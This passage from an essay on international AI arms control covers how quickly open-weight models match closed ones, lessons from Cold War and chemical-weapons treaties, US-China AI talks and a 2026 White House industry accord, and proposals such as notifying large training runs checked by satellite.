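Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, can make the delay much shorter. Lamberth and Scharre found that free equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If someone publishes an equivalent model after three months, the buyer above waits three months instead of 36. Chip controls would then mainly limit how many copies the buyer could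 run, and how fast.

The gap may have changed since. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed that its new open-weight model scored 46 on a widely used index of AI performance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, gave the best closed model 58. These scores cannot be converted directly into a gap in months. Because Xiaomi is a Chinese company, the US government could not have kept its model private by regulating American companies.

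Governments also have strong reasons not to limit AI development. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit the development of a technology that they considered very important for their security and that had no military substitute. The Cold War record mostly supports him. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones, and the missile treaties left both superpowers with large arsenals.

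Horowitz and Kahn point out that AI's value comes gradually. A government gains something from every small improvement, so it is always tempted to cheat a little. But a small violation also does less harm to the other side than a single hidden bomb would, so an AI agreement might survive with weaker verification.

Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero, but private ownership is less of an obstacle to control than it seems. The OPCW already inspects private chemical plants, and the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Companies may be easier to watch than a secret state laboratory, because they have investors, customers and employees who can report wrongdoing. However, a developer's most valuable secrets are often the code and methods an inspector would want to see.

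For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them instead of who has them. Klyman and Piliero propose that the United States and China agree to limit AI in influence operations, much as their presidents pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Such rules don't require inspecting anyone's models, but governments can respond only after the harm, and the response can be slow. OPCW members took about seven years to suspend Syria's voting rights over its gas attacks, even though such attacks leave victims and chemical traces that a covert influence campaign would not.

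### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk about AI risks, but their announcements fell well short of arms control. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

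On 29 September Trump and six American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An outside auditor could improve on the Biological Weapons Convention, under which states only report on themselves. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no Chinese developer signed it.

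Earlier arms control also began with modest steps. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings of the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, many of which achieved little. They think American and Soviet negotiators later had an easier task because only two governments needed to agree. The United States and China have a similar advantage in controlling the largest training runs, but not the smaller models that many others can build.

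Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments notify each other of large training runs, following the example of a US-Soviet agreement that requires warning of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Each government could partly check the other's notices with satellites, because the largest runs need far more than 10 megawatts of power. Satellites could reveal a large new data centre that the other government had not disclosed, but they could not show what it was training.
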